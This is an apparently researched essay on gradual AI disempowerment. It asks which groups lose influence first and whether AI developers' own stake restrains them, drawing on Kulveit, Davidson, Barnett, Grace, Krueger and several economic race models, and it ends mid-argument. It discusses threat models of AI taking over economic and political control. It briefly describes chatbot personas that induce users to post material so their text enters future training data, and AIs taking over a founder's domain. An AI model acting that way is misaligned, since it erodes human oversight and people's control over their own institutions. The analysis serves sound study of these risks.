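# Who loses influence first in gradual AI disempowerment, and whether AI developers feel the cost in time to stop it

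## What gradual disempowerment is and why timing matters

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence replaces people in them, without a sudden takeover. People hand over work, then decisions, and eventually can no longer change where things are heading. Most later writers discuss the idea as presented in *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML that first circulated in a longer version in January 2025. *Position* classes the outcome as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's power to shape its own future.

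Gradual disempowerment affects people at different times. Some lose their jobs early, while others grow much richer for years before it harms them, if it ever does. The second group is most likely to include AI developers, meaning the companies that build the most capable AI and the founders, executives, staff and investors who run or own them. If developers expect the damage to reach them decades after it reaches everyone else, that may greatly weaken the common reassurance that they will not wreck a world they have to live in themselves.

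### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues ask what keeps large institutions working roughly in people's interests. Part of the answer is explicit control, through voting and consumer choice. The other part is implicit, and nobody designed it. Firms, governments and cultural bodies cannot function without people, so they have to keep them fed, trained and reasonably cooperative. An employer who cares nothing for her staff still pays them because she needs their work, and AI that does the same work removes that reason to pay them.

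The thesis is about incentives and does not require any AI system to plot against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI can worsen faults institutions already have. A company that profits from selling people things they later regret buying will sell more of them with better tools.

Not everyone accepts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the longer version, Tom Davidson says that the most convincing scenarios either depend on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims other than those their developers or users intend) or end in power concentration, where a few people keep control and nearly everyone else loses it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes that second outcome as the political disempowerment of almost all humans. The exception matters to this disagreement because the people who kept power would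 probably include some developers.

### Economy, culture and state

In the economy, gradual disempowerment works through wages. Firms pay people for work, people spend the pay, and their spending steers what firms produce. Suppose an insurer replaces its claims handlers with an AI service at a tenth of the cost. The handlers lose their wages, and the savings go to the insurer's owners and the AI supplier. If most firms do the same, households that live on wages account for a shrinking share of total spending, and producers have less reason to cater to them. Davidson objects that human owners would still receive income from capital, so human wants would keep directing production. But he also expects those owners to be a small fraction of humanity. His objection therefore concerns whether owners would also lose influence, not whether wage earners would.

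Culture depends on people in a less obvious way. A belief that left its holders unable to work or to feed themselves has tended to die out with them, and this has kept culture within limits that people can live with. Davidson, though a critic, thinks Kulveit and colleagues are right that those limits lapse once output no longer depends on human labour. One route by which culture could then drift appears in *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, where a co-author of the 2025 paper describes chatbot personas that get their users to post material on Reddit. Developers train later models on text from the internet, so a persona that prompts a lot of posting leaves more of itself for the next model to learn from than one that prompts none. No person has to want this result. (The roundup is a digest of links with commentary, and it gives no measure of how common such personas are.)

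Tax is the plainest mechanism by which citizens could lose influence over the state. A government that relies on income tax needs its citizens to work, which gives it reasons to run schools and courts and to listen when taxpayers object. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have fewer such reasons. The roundup's author and his colleagues made this case in *The Economist*, arguing that people who pay no tax find it much harder to protect their interests.

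Norway is the usual counterexample, since it has about $2 trillion of oil wealth and remains a democracy. The same roundup covers a dispute over whether that wealth has done other harm, such as high rates of sick leave and of dropping out of school, and draws no firm lesson. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the thesis is about a state that needs neither its citizens' money nor their work. Oil money pays for about a quarter of Norwegian government spending, so the state still has to find most of its budget elsewhere, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army.

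Governments may also hand some decisions to AI. Albania appointed an AI system named Diella as a minister, hoping it would gradually take on public procurement and reduce corruption. The government built Diella with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models, so a task that belonged to Albanian officials would depend on the products of two American companies.

Losses of human influence in the economy, politics or culture spread to the other two because the three affect one another. Kulveit and colleagues describe how economic power shapes political decisions and the stories a society tells about itself, while changes in culture alter how people vote and what they buy. The roundup's author used to illustrate this with AI systems that lobby politicians for people who have grown rich from AI. He now uses a more ordinary example, a $100 million effort with human lobbyists and AI industry money, which he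 attributes to OpenAI and the venture capital firm a16z. If such lobbying defeats a tax on AI profits, for instance, the people who would have received the proceeds have less to spend on the next campaign.

All of this assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, argues that these accounts all assume uninterrupted technological progress, sometimes without stating it. This assumption matters for timing as well as likelihood. If a war, a crash or a ban stopped progress halfway, the losses up to then would remain, with some people already badly hurt and others better off than when it began.

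### Getting richer while losing influence

The losses differ in type as well as timing. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or even grow richer, but they control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs or influence outcomes.

Relative disempowerment can happen even as a household's income grows. If its income doubles while the economy grows tenfold, its share of total income falls to a fifth of what it was. Its members would not feel poor, and they might well say AI had been good for them. Absolute disempowerment begins when the household's income drops below what it needs to live on and no vote, strike or lawsuit can bring it back.

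Income, wealth and influence usually go together, but they can separate during gradual disempowerment. Income is what a person receives each year, wealth is what she owns, and influence is her ability to change what happens. Wages could end while income from capital continues, as Davidson expects. A person with a large shareholding would then barely notice, while a person with only a salary would lose nearly everything. Influence is harder to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it as people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI.

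On that definition, delegation is not in itself a loss of influence. A patient who lets a surgeon operate can still change hospitals, and shareholders who let managers run a company can still vote them out. On the same account, disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to regain it. The intervention window is the period before that point, when those who want to stop or reverse the loss still can. People may live comfortably throughout this period. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explicitly allows that humanity could stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose its influence.

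### The shared-fate argument

According to the shared-fate argument, developers will avoid an AI catastrophe because it would harm them too. A founder's wealth would be useless if the founder were dead or powerless, so developers will slow down or stop before the danger becomes real.

The argument best fits the kind of disaster its proponents had in mind. In older accounts of AI catastrophe, AI systems seize control quickly, and the founder of an AI company loses everything on the same day as his customers. The LessWrong forum discussion *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* asks whether a chief executive who values his own survival, and who believes that superintelligence is both near and bad, would keep putting money into more capable systems. The question loses much of its force if superintelligence is not near. It also weakens if the harm does not reach everyone together, because a founder who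 can gain for ten years while others lose faces a different choice.

Katja Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) argues that when a harm is merely probable or far enough off, people who take the risk can still enjoy the benefits that arrive before it. In one example, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. He believes that paying such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and he cares about that, but he hires the AI because his own fee adds very little to the problem and he saves a lot of money. The example does not carry over to developers without further argument, because the client is one customer among millions and a founder's decisions have far more effect.

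### Four people in one slow scenario

Different people can lose influence many years apart, as an invented example shows. Over twenty years, AI improves steadily, no system rebels, and governments do little to interfere. The example follows a claims handler at an insurance company, a retired teacher who lives on a state pension and votes in every election, a woman who owns an accounting software firm, and a man who founded what becomes the leading AI company. The years in the table are made up; only their order matters.

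| Person | Income | Wealth | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | Falls sharply in year 5 | Savings gone by year 7 | Lost at work from year 3 |
| Voter | Rises throughout | Little change | Fades between years 8 and 14 |
| Owner of the rival firm | Profits collapse in year 6 | Kept, because she sells in time | Lost from year 4 |
| Founder | Rises throughout | Rises throughout | Grows until year 15, mostly gone by year 18 |

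The claims handler loses influence before she loses money. In year 3, her employer finds that two people with AI tools can do the work of ten. She still has her job and full salary, but a threat to resign or strike no longer worries anybody. When the company closes her department two years later, she has nothing to bargain with.

The teacher's case is the opposite. The government taxes AI profits and raises his pension, so by year 14 he is better off than he has ever been. By then, though, most of its revenue comes from a few companies, and ministers rely on those companies' systems to draft the budget. His vote still counts as it did before, but the parties no longer propose anything the companies would seriously resist. He has suffered relative disempowerment, which could become absolute if someone in power decided that pensions were a waste of money. While he was teaching he could have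 earned back lost savings, but now that he has stopped, he could not earn back a lost pension.

The turning point for the software owner comes in year 4, when she signs a contract to rebuild her product on the leading company's model because her customers expect it. From then on, that company sets her costs and can cut her off. Her profits hold up for two more years, then collapse, and she sells the firm and invests the money. By any measure of wealth she comes out of the transition well, but she no longer has any say over the product, the staff or the market she spent her career in.

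The founder benefits in every respect for fifteen years. Then his rivals begin to let AI systems choose research projects and negotiate with suppliers without human review, and he follows because waiting for review now puts him at a disadvantage. By year 18 he can still approve or refuse what the systems propose, but he can no longer judge it, and the board would replace him if he refused too often. He still earns money from his shares. He might not be able to name the month he lost control, and some writers doubt that people in his position would lose it at all.

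The founder loses influence fifteen years after the office worker does. For most of that time, he has evidence that AI is hurting people, but he is gaining from it and has lost nothing himself. This gap is an assumption of the scenario, though, and other assumptions would shrink or reverse it. If a government nationalised the company in year 6, the founder would lose control while the teacher's vote still mattered. A better-funded competitor could do to him in year 4 what he does to the software owner. Nobody knows at the start which founder will end up leading, so many people who set out to build AI companies should expect an outcome closer to the software owner's than to his.

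### What the 2025 paper leaves open about the order

Kulveit and colleagues do not offer a timetable of this kind. They argue that the end state is an effectively irreversible loss of influence for all of humanity, but they say little about which groups would lose it first. Their mechanism does suggest a partial order. People who live by their work should be among the first, because their influence depends on being needed and should go when the need does. The implications are less clear for people whose influence comes from owning the AI. Davidson raises this gap as an objection, finding little argument in the paper that, without misalignment, everyone would lose influence. He finds the story much more convincing if most people lose their influence while those who own capital and control AI keep theirs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also leaves unresolved how influence is distributed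 among people.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a later study of how people use AI assistants that shares two authors with the 2025 paper, comes closest to giving a sequence. Before people compete with AI systems that act on their own, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI working together. In that phase, people lose jobs to other people with better tools, and the company that supplies the tools gains from both. That fits the founder's fifteen good years. But *Who's in Charge?* also raises the possibility that such teams win on speed and cost while their output drifts away from what people working without AI would have valued. If so, the humans on these teams could lose influence over their own work well before they see any sign of it in their income. That would include developers, who use these tools as heavily as anyone.

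## The case that developers' own stake restrains them

Under the shared-fate argument, even a founder who cares about nobody else has a reason to stop before AI kills him. The argument can therefore persuade people who don't trust companies' promises about safety.

Matthew Barnett made a careful version of this argument in May 2025, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most capable people at nearly everything.) The post described a coordination problem in which everyone in the industry may privately think that racing is madness, but nobody wants to urge caution while others push ahead. Barnett denied that developers face this kind of problem.

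### Why nobody can pass on the risk of extinction

Barnett starts from a model by the economist Chad Jones in which faster AI development permanently raises consumption but also raises the chance that AI kills everyone. In the model, the same people receive the gains and face the danger. The best policy is then to speed up until the extra growth no longer outweighs the extra risk.

Barnett argues that AI-caused extinction would not be an externality, which is a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. A factory can pour its waste into a river and leave the people downstream to deal with it, but an AI system that destroyed the world would also kill the engineers and investors behind it. The main benefits of AI, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would spread widely too. Each company's own interests therefore already include much of what matters to society. The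 companies hold billions of dollars in equity that a catastrophe would wipe out, and their founders and staff "live in the metaphorical blast radius just like everyone else".

On this view, the companies only appear to be acting against their own interests by racing. Barnett thinks they disagree about how much growth matters and how sharply risk rises as AI improves. A company that thinks the risk is tiny will move fast even without pressure from competitors.

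Others argue that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, have a personal stake because money could not save their families if AI went badly. One version compares them to a king who orders a new vaccine for all his subjects and takes the same dose himself, so that he dies too if the chemistry is wrong. Defenders of the argument consider this shared risk a stronger check than any promise to debate critics.

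### Ignorance or externality

Even if externalities are not the main problem, developers might still do great harm, and Barnett attributes this risk to ignorance. Nobody can easily predict what happens when AI spreads through a whole society over decades, so developers may act unwisely even without an incentive to act badly.

The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If the problem is an externality, a tax on AI development, or regulation with a similar effect, makes developers pay for the harm they do to others. If developers would avoid the harm but can't foresee it, a tax helps much less, and they need research into how AI is likely to affect the world.

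Competition weakens this argument, even when the danger is sudden extinction, because each company decides only about the risk it adds. Suppose that five companies can each move faster by adding 2 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, and that each would accept 3 points to get ahead of its rivals. All five speed up. The total risk rises by about 10 points and nobody gains a lead, so all of them would have preferred an agreement to hold back. The numbers are invented, but the motive is an ordinary commercial one, since a company whose models are a few months behind may have to sell at a loss while the leader earns a healthy margin.

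Barnett accepts that this incentive exists and that competition speeds up development, but he doubts that competition makes the pace much faster than would be best for everyone. He suggests that if companies wanted a general slowdown but felt forced to keep up, they would lobby for measures that slowed everybody, and he knew of no such lobbying when he wrote. Such lobbying would be evidence against his view, but its absence is weaker evidence for it, because a company that wants an agreement might not ask for one if it doubts that the agreement would hold.

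Ignorance and externality are also hard to separate. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* gives the example of a homeowner who knows that his roof will fail in ten years. He has a reason to repair it even if he plans to sell this year, because a sound roof raises the price. That works only if buyers can tell a good roof from a bad one. With AI, people disagree about whether the harm is real and when it would appear, and the same piece argues that this uncertainty makes the externality worse. If investors cannot tell whether a company's products will do damage in twenty years, its shares will not fall today. Research into long-run effects would then help a tax or a market to work, but it would not replace them or be replaced by them.

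### Extending the argument to slow harm

Barnett's case is about extinction, so a defender has to add some steps to apply it to gradual disempowerment. One is that developers can foresee harms that would reach them late and need not wait to feel them. They know the technology better than most people and can follow the debate about its effects. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson adds that if companies solve misalignment, the people in charge could consult truthful AI advisers more capable than any human expert, who would tell them if they were about to lose control.

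A warning about a disaster decades away helps only if the people warned care about it. Davidson considers a trade in which a group raises its relative status by 5% over the next twenty years and accepts a 1% higher chance of catastrophe after that. He expects most people to refuse, because they will know they have long lives ahead of them. A 40-year-old founder who expects to live to 150 would see a disaster fifty years from now as one that would happen to him.

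Wealth should also make developers more careful. A second billion dollars buys its owner little that the first did not, while he would lose everything if he died. Davidson similarly thinks that people in general should become more averse to risk once they can count on an excellent quality of life. In one of the models in Currie's draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), racing makes the competitors richer, and they stop once they are rich enough. The outcome is often still inefficient, however, so wealth alone does not ensure that they stop at the right time.

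Finally, developers are few enough to bargain with each other. Millions of claims handlers could hardly agree on how to respond to AI, but Davidson counts only a few leading companies and countries, controlled by dozens of people. They would have to decide repeatedly whether to keep an agreement to slow down. A company might gain by breaking the agreement in a single round, but over many rounds the others can retaliate, so keeping it can be the better choice. Governments could also regulate the companies, and AI itself might make agreements easier to reach.

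### What has to be true for the argument to work

Self-interest will restrain developers only if they believe the harm is coming and will reach them personally. The harm must also be large and near enough to matter to them. One company's restraint must change the outcome too, because otherwise even a founder who fears the harm has no selfish reason to slow down.

| Condition | Sudden catastrophe | Gradual disempowerment |
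|---|---|---|
| Developers believe the harm is coming | Some do, with widely differing estimates | Harder, because the early years look like success |
| It reaches them personally | Yes, together with everyone else | Later than others, or perhaps never |
| It is large for them | They lose everything | They may lose influence and stay rich |
| It is near enough to matter | Yes, if very capable AI is near | Possibly decades away |
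| One company's restraint changes the outcome | Mainly if it has a wide lead | Doubtful, but there is more time to bargain |

Company heads have kept building AI despite believing it is dangerous, even when the danger they feared was sudden. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* collects statements they made in 2023. Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", and Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Barnett can reply that they thought the likely benefits were worth the risk.

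A slow loss of influence makes the belief harder to form, because business goes well for years and each step looks reasonable. Davidson, briefly arguing against his own view, describes how the warnings could fail as well. Companies might stop offering truthful AI on certain subjects because the answers made them look bad, then avoid admitting this internally, until their own staff had no truthful system to consult. He finds the story coherent but doubts it would go that far, since employees would have strong reasons to want honest answers and the company could run a truthful model for its own use.

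Extinction and gradual disempowerment differ most in whether the harm reaches developers personally. Extinction would kill developers along with everyone else, but influence is partly relative, so one group can gain what another loses. As long as the insurer and its AI supplier gain from replacing the claims handlers, the comparison to a factory polluting a river is fair, and Barnett's main reason for setting externalities aside does not apply. Developers may lose influence later. If they never do, as Davidson expects in the absence of misalignment, the shared-fate argument fails.

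Even if disempowerment does reach developers, it might be only relative. Davidson, who also argues the other side in the same passage, writes that the elites are "not going to die" and that their selfish incentives to prevent the outcome are therefore weak. They would lose their say in humanity's long-term future, which few people consider when planning their careers.

This also weakens the point about wealth. Being rich makes a person careful with his life, but not obviously with power he still expects to have in ten years. If he mostly wants to stay ahead of his rivals, another billion may still matter to him. Barnett thinks that motive is less common than people suppose. He regards Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as conventional chief executives who want profits and market share, and Elon Musk, who fears rivals controlling AGI, as unusual. But conventional chief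 executives profit from selling the systems that displace people, so they have no special reason to stop early.

Developers' own stake restrains them less when the harm is delayed. In the story of the king, nobody would go on using a vaccine that killed everyone within a week. But if it harmed some people at once and killed others ten years later, and a neighbouring country offered the king a very profitable deal to distribute it, he could accept without being wicked. Some advisers will always tell him that the danger is speculative, and he would only need to listen to them. A slow loss of influence makes the danger even easier for developers to dismiss. Some might openly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Others would reach the same outcome without ever choosing it.

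The last condition is already weak in the sudden case. *Human-Level AI Is Not Inevitable*, an article in Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, reports that people inside AI companies usually reason that if they don't build it, someone else will, and less responsibly. A founder who believes this thinks that stopping would change only who wins. *Against Racing to AGI*, a draft paper by Leonard Dung and a co-author, disputes this belief. It argues that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives. Currie's second model suggests that restraint could work if one team has a large enough lead, because that team may be able to choose the level of safety that is best for society and still win. Trust between the teams also improves the result.

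Gradual disempowerment makes restraint by one company look even less useful, because no single product causes the loss of influence. If the leading company refused to sell AI that handles insurance claims, a rival would probably sell it within months, and the claims handlers would lose their jobs anyway. More time does give companies more chances to reach an agreement, which is Davidson's best point. But he lists obstacles when he argues the other side. The relevant people might number in the hundreds, counting officials, owners and senior staff. Checking that a rival's AI will keep to a deal could require inspecting all the data and code behind it, which a foreign government is unlikely to allow. The parties would also have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, and there may be no division they all consider fair.

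### What company leaders have said about their own stake

If developers restrained themselves out of fear for their own future, some of them would probably say so. Public statements are poor evidence of private beliefs, especially from people who need to reassure investors and regulators, but they show which harms developers' leaders are willing to describe.

Altman became a father in 2025. In an interview that Fortune (2025) reported in August, he said that having a child had rewired all of his priorities. People had told him they were glad, because he would now make better decisions for humanity. He replied that he "really wanted to get it right before" and still did. A supporter of the shared-fate argument can take this to mean that he was already careful, but by his own account, a new and very personal stake did not change his aims.

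In a later interview that Fox News covered, Altman said people often ask whether being a father makes him feel more responsible for not destroying the world with AI. Asked when he would let his son use AI, he said "Not for a while". Keeping a toddler away from a chatbot is easy, but Altman cannot keep his son out of an economy that no longer needs people, and he does not seem to expect that world to be a bad one. Fortune quoted him in 2026 as saying that computers will be smarter than his son for the boy's whole life. He expects that this will not seem strange to his son, because people adapt so well.

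Altman's fullest account of slow change is a post on his own blog, *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He expects the transformation to happen bit by bit, with "whole classes of jobs going away" while the world grows rich enough to consider new social policies. He thinks living through it will feel "impressive but manageable". He sees a danger in one person, company or country holding too much of the technology, and wants superintelligence to become cheap and widely available once developers have solved alignment. He does not discuss whether people in his own position could lose influence.

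The essay therefore describes something close to the early years of gradual disempowerment and treats it as mostly good news. Altman took a similar view on Theo Von's podcast in July 2025, arguing that people would find a way to feel like "the main characters" even if AI did everything that humans used to do (Fortune, 2025). Kulveit and colleagues could agree with that prediction and still be worried, because people can feel central to events that they no longer influence. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also rejected full automation as a goal. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* takes its title from a note in which they set out the company's plans in 2026. They have therefore at least considered full automation as a possible outcome, but rejecting it as a goal does not settle who would stop it if competition pushed the industry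 that way.

Amodei is more openly worried. In a January 2026 essay covered by Quartz, he wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether human institutions are mature enough to use it. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares those institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits struggle to rouse in defence of his own forest. These fears are for society as a whole, and what he fears would affect him only as one of its members.

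In the January essay, Amodei also calls the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". This counts against Barnett's diagnosis, because a chief executive who describes both the danger and the financial temptation is not simply ignorant. Barnett could answer that Amodei has weighed the risk and still thinks the benefits are larger. But if Amodei is right about the trap, developers can see a danger clearly and still find it very hard to stop.

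## The case that the cost reaches developers too late

A founder can understand the danger, want to avoid it and still do better for himself by going ahead. He profits from AI within a few years, while the first losses fall on other people, such as the claims handler whose work his product now does. His own loss is decades away and may never come. If he stops, he expects a rival to sell the same product, so he would give up the profit and still face the loss.

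According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence, companies have less reason to pay for safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The harms of gradual disempowerment are all three. The claims handler cannot easily prove which company's model caused her to lose her job, and no court would award the retired teacher damages for politicians taking less notice of his vote.

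Owners feel the early losses least, as the position paper *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) also argues. Growth can hide the loss from everyone. In the longer version of their paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues warn that during relative disempowerment, apparent prosperity could mask the shift in power. A founder looking at the economic figures in those years would think his product was working.

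### Caring about humanity and going ahead anyway

Katja Grace argues in an analysis for AI Impacts that even people who strongly dislike the idea of human extinction might contribute to it for benefits that arrive first, unless they value humanity's survival enormously more than everything else in their lives.

One of her examples is much closer to a developer's position than the client who hires an AI lawyer. A person can deploy the largest model anyone has built or try to call the project off. He believes that models become an existential threat at some size, but he thinks there is only a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. Calling the project off would badly damage his career, and he values humanity's future less than ten times as much as that career. A 1% risk to humanity's future therefore matters less to him than a tenth of his career, so he deploys.

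The reasoning looks worse when he repeats it. If every new model carries its own 1% risk and he decides the same way fifty times, the total risk is about 40%, yet stopping never seems worthwhile in any single decision. A slow loss of influence would involve far more decisions, each with a smaller effect.

Grace adds that the downside shrinks further for a decision-maker who believes others will deploy equally dangerous systems whatever he does, because his restraint would then prevent almost nothing. If many people believe this, even those who would refuse if the decision were theirs alone have a reason to go ahead. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* applies the same reasoning to staff, since an engineer who resigns changes the outcome only by the gap in ability between him and his replacement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study based on the judgements of 272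 experts, describes a collective-action problem among companies, in which a developer that slows down bears the competitive disadvantage itself while the safety benefits go to society at large.

Grace reasons from examples and offers little data. Her closest thing to evidence is a remark that people rarely send much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. That shows how people treat strangers, but the argument that developers feel the harm too late also depends on people neglecting harm to themselves when it is far enough away.

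### A hundred good years

David Krueger, a co-author of the 2025 paper, thinks some people would accept such a harm knowingly. Replying to Davidson in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he describes a deal that a powerful person might make, to be "rich and powerful for the next hundred years" and then have his AI take over his domain and do as it pleases.

More importantly, Krueger argues that each person who takes the deal pressures others to take it. Suppose one founder lets AI run his company without review, and another refuses because she cares what happens in a century. Within a few years he has most of the customers, and she may have to sell. She can have long-term influence only if her company survives, so she may copy him even though she would never have chosen the deal without that pressure. Krueger believes the AI race already works like this.

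Davidson replied that the story seemed to involve misalignment, since otherwise the founder could hand his domain to an AI that represented his interests and lose nothing. Krueger denied this, saying that people would trade long-term aims for short-term ones, as they already do. What he called his true objection was that he expects safe systems to perform much worse than unsafe ones, so companies might know how to align AI and still not do it because competition would punish those who did.

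Much therefore depends on how much worse an aligned system performs than an unsafe one. If it is almost as good, the founder can keep his domain with little sacrifice and has no reason to accept Krueger's deal. If it is half as good, his caution puts him at a disadvantage every year to rivals who use unsafe systems. Neither Krueger nor Davidson estimates the difference. Davidson also finds it hard to see why people would never manage to regain control if the AI systems were not seeking power.

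### A worked example

A small model with invented numbers shows how much the date of a loss can matter. If a founder goes ahead, he gains 1 unit a year for ten years, but he also has a 10% chance of personally losing 100 units in year T, after which he gains nothing more. If he holds back, he gains and loses nothing.

He also discounts, which means giving a cost or benefit less weight the further off it lies. At 5% a year, a loss thirty years away counts for about 22% of the same loss today. The expected cost is the probability times the loss times that weight:

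Expected cost = 0.1 × 100 × e^(−0.05T)

The expected gain is the sum of the discounted yearly gains, allowing for the 10% chance that the gains stop early. If the loss comes after year ten, it doesn't interrupt the gains, and they are worth (1 − e^(−0.5)) / 0.05, or about 7.9 units.

| Case | Expected cost | Expected gain | Does he go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in year 2 | 9.0 | 7.3 | No |
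| Loss in year 5.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | Indifferent |
| Loss in year 30 | 2.2 | 7.9 | Yes |
| Year 30, 1% discount rate | 7.4 | 9.5 | Yes |
| Year 30, loss of 400 units | 8.9 | 7.9 | No |
| Year 2, he can protect half of what he would lose | 4.5 | 7.3 | Yes |
| Year 2, a rival would cause the same risk anyway | 0 | 7.3 | Yes |

A founder who would stop if a loss came in year 2 goes ahead if the same loss, with the same probability, would come in year 30. A more patient founder, who discounts at 1%, still goes ahead despite the year-30 loss.

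These numbers are evenly balanced before discounting, however. The expected cost and the total gain are both 10 units, so any positive discount rate favours going ahead if the loss comes after year ten. The size of loss that would stop him is more informative. It is about 350 units for a loss in year 30, or 35 times his total gain, and about 960 units for a loss in year 50. A higher probability has the same effect as a larger loss, so a loss of 100 units in year 30 would stop him only if he put its chance above 35%.

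A developer is much more willing to go ahead if he can protect part of what he has, for instance by selling shares early. In the year 2 case, he goes ahead if he can avoid about a fifth of the loss. Avoiding 30% is enough even if the loss would come on the first day. A loss of 400 units in year 30 would otherwise stop him, but he goes ahead if he can avoid about an eighth of it.

A rival who goes ahead anyway affects the founder's decision most. The founder then faces the 10% risk whatever he does, so only the gain matters to his choice. In the year 2 case, holding back makes sense for him only if it would cut the risk from 10% to below 2%. A founder with four or five serious competitors would rarely believe that it would.

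The same arithmetic applies to Krueger's deal. Suppose a founder gains 1 unit a year for a hundred years and then loses 100 units for certain. At a 5% annual discount rate, the gains are worth about 20 units today and the loss less than 1. Even at 1%, the gains are worth 63 and the loss 37.

Real people do not decide like this, and putting wealth, influence and death on one scale is crude. Still, the discount rate matters especially because danger may change it. Growiec and Prettner, cited by the finance scholar David Tan, find that people become more impatient as existential risk rises and therefore invest less in reducing it. A founder's fear of AI could then lead them to give less weight to the distant future.

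### Models in which developers bear part of the harm

Some formal economic models of AI risk leave out developers' own interests. One is the model Barnett relies on, from Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In it, the choice between continuing rapid AI progress and stopping depends on how strongly people dislike risk, and on whether ever more consumption keeps making them better off or eventually adds almost nothing. A social planner makes that choice, according to Markus' Academy's (2023) summary of a lecture by Jones. A social planner is an economist's imaginary decision-maker who weighs everyone's interests, so the calculation includes all of the harm.

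*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also models a benevolent planner, but varies the date of the disaster. If extinction can come only at the moment AI takes over, the planner accepts a risk of up to 0.28%. If the main danger comes fifty years later, alongside a tiny immediate risk, the planner accepts a chance of up to 1.2%. The delay makes even an unselfish decision-maker about four times as tolerant of the risk. Both figures are far below the 10% to 25% that Amodei gave for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, so Krueger's hundred years would not be enough, although losing one's domain is not as bad as extinction.

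In other models, firms make the decisions and outsiders bear part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy of many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may cause a disaster at an unknown time, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. The best policy is to adopt it slowly and learn along the way, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Firms adopt too fast if they bear only part of the damage. They can also adopt in the wrong order, since the most harmful uses may be profitable. The paper's example is AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company.

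Their learning rule also shows why calm years might mislead a founder. Suppose he starts with a 10% belief in an eventual disaster. If he expects it to take about ten years on average, ten quiet years should lower his belief to about 4%. If he expects it to take thirty, the same ten years should lower it only to about 7%. A founder who pictures a sudden catastrophe will therefore take much more comfort from a good decade than one who pictures a slow loss of influence. (The rule is theirs and the numbers are invented.)

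In their model, regulation can close the gap. A tax set separately for each sector restores the best outcome, and if that is impossible, the government can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, are less hopeful about taxes. In their model, a single developer decides whether to release an algorithm at once or test it first on a limited group. The developer ignores part of the harm to others and is more optimistic about that harm than the rest of society, so the two problems that Barnett separates, externality and ignorance, occur together. Regulators cannot see what the developer believes, so they cannot set a tax that corrects its choices. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that regulators first decide whether to require a trial, then use the results to approve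 or withdraw the product.

In April 2026 Anthropic voluntarily restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about its risks before releasing it more widely. This is some evidence that developers will hold back a product without being forced. But a trial works best for harms that show up among the people in it. If three insurers tested a claims-handling system, they would find mistakes and fraud but learn very little about what happens to a country where no insurer employs claims handlers.

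A company is more careful when it could be harmed itself. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms that give AI agents access to their computer systems. In the model, fear of a breach can lead a firm to deploy less AI than it would if there were no risk. But when part of the damage falls on customers and partners, the firm still deploys more than is best for society. Barnett and his critics could both cite this result, because self-interest restrains the firm, but not enough.

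### A race in which everyone would suffer

The models in which developers bear only part of the harm support the late-cost argument, but only under that assumption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without it. In Tan's model, two competitors still race even though both suffer equally if AI goes wrong, as the shared-fate argument requires.

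In Tan's model the leader pays a cost I to deploy first. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise, both suffer a ruin that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The ruin term, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a competitor leads or follows, so it cancels out when he compares the two. He prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not depend on D, the size of the catastrophe.

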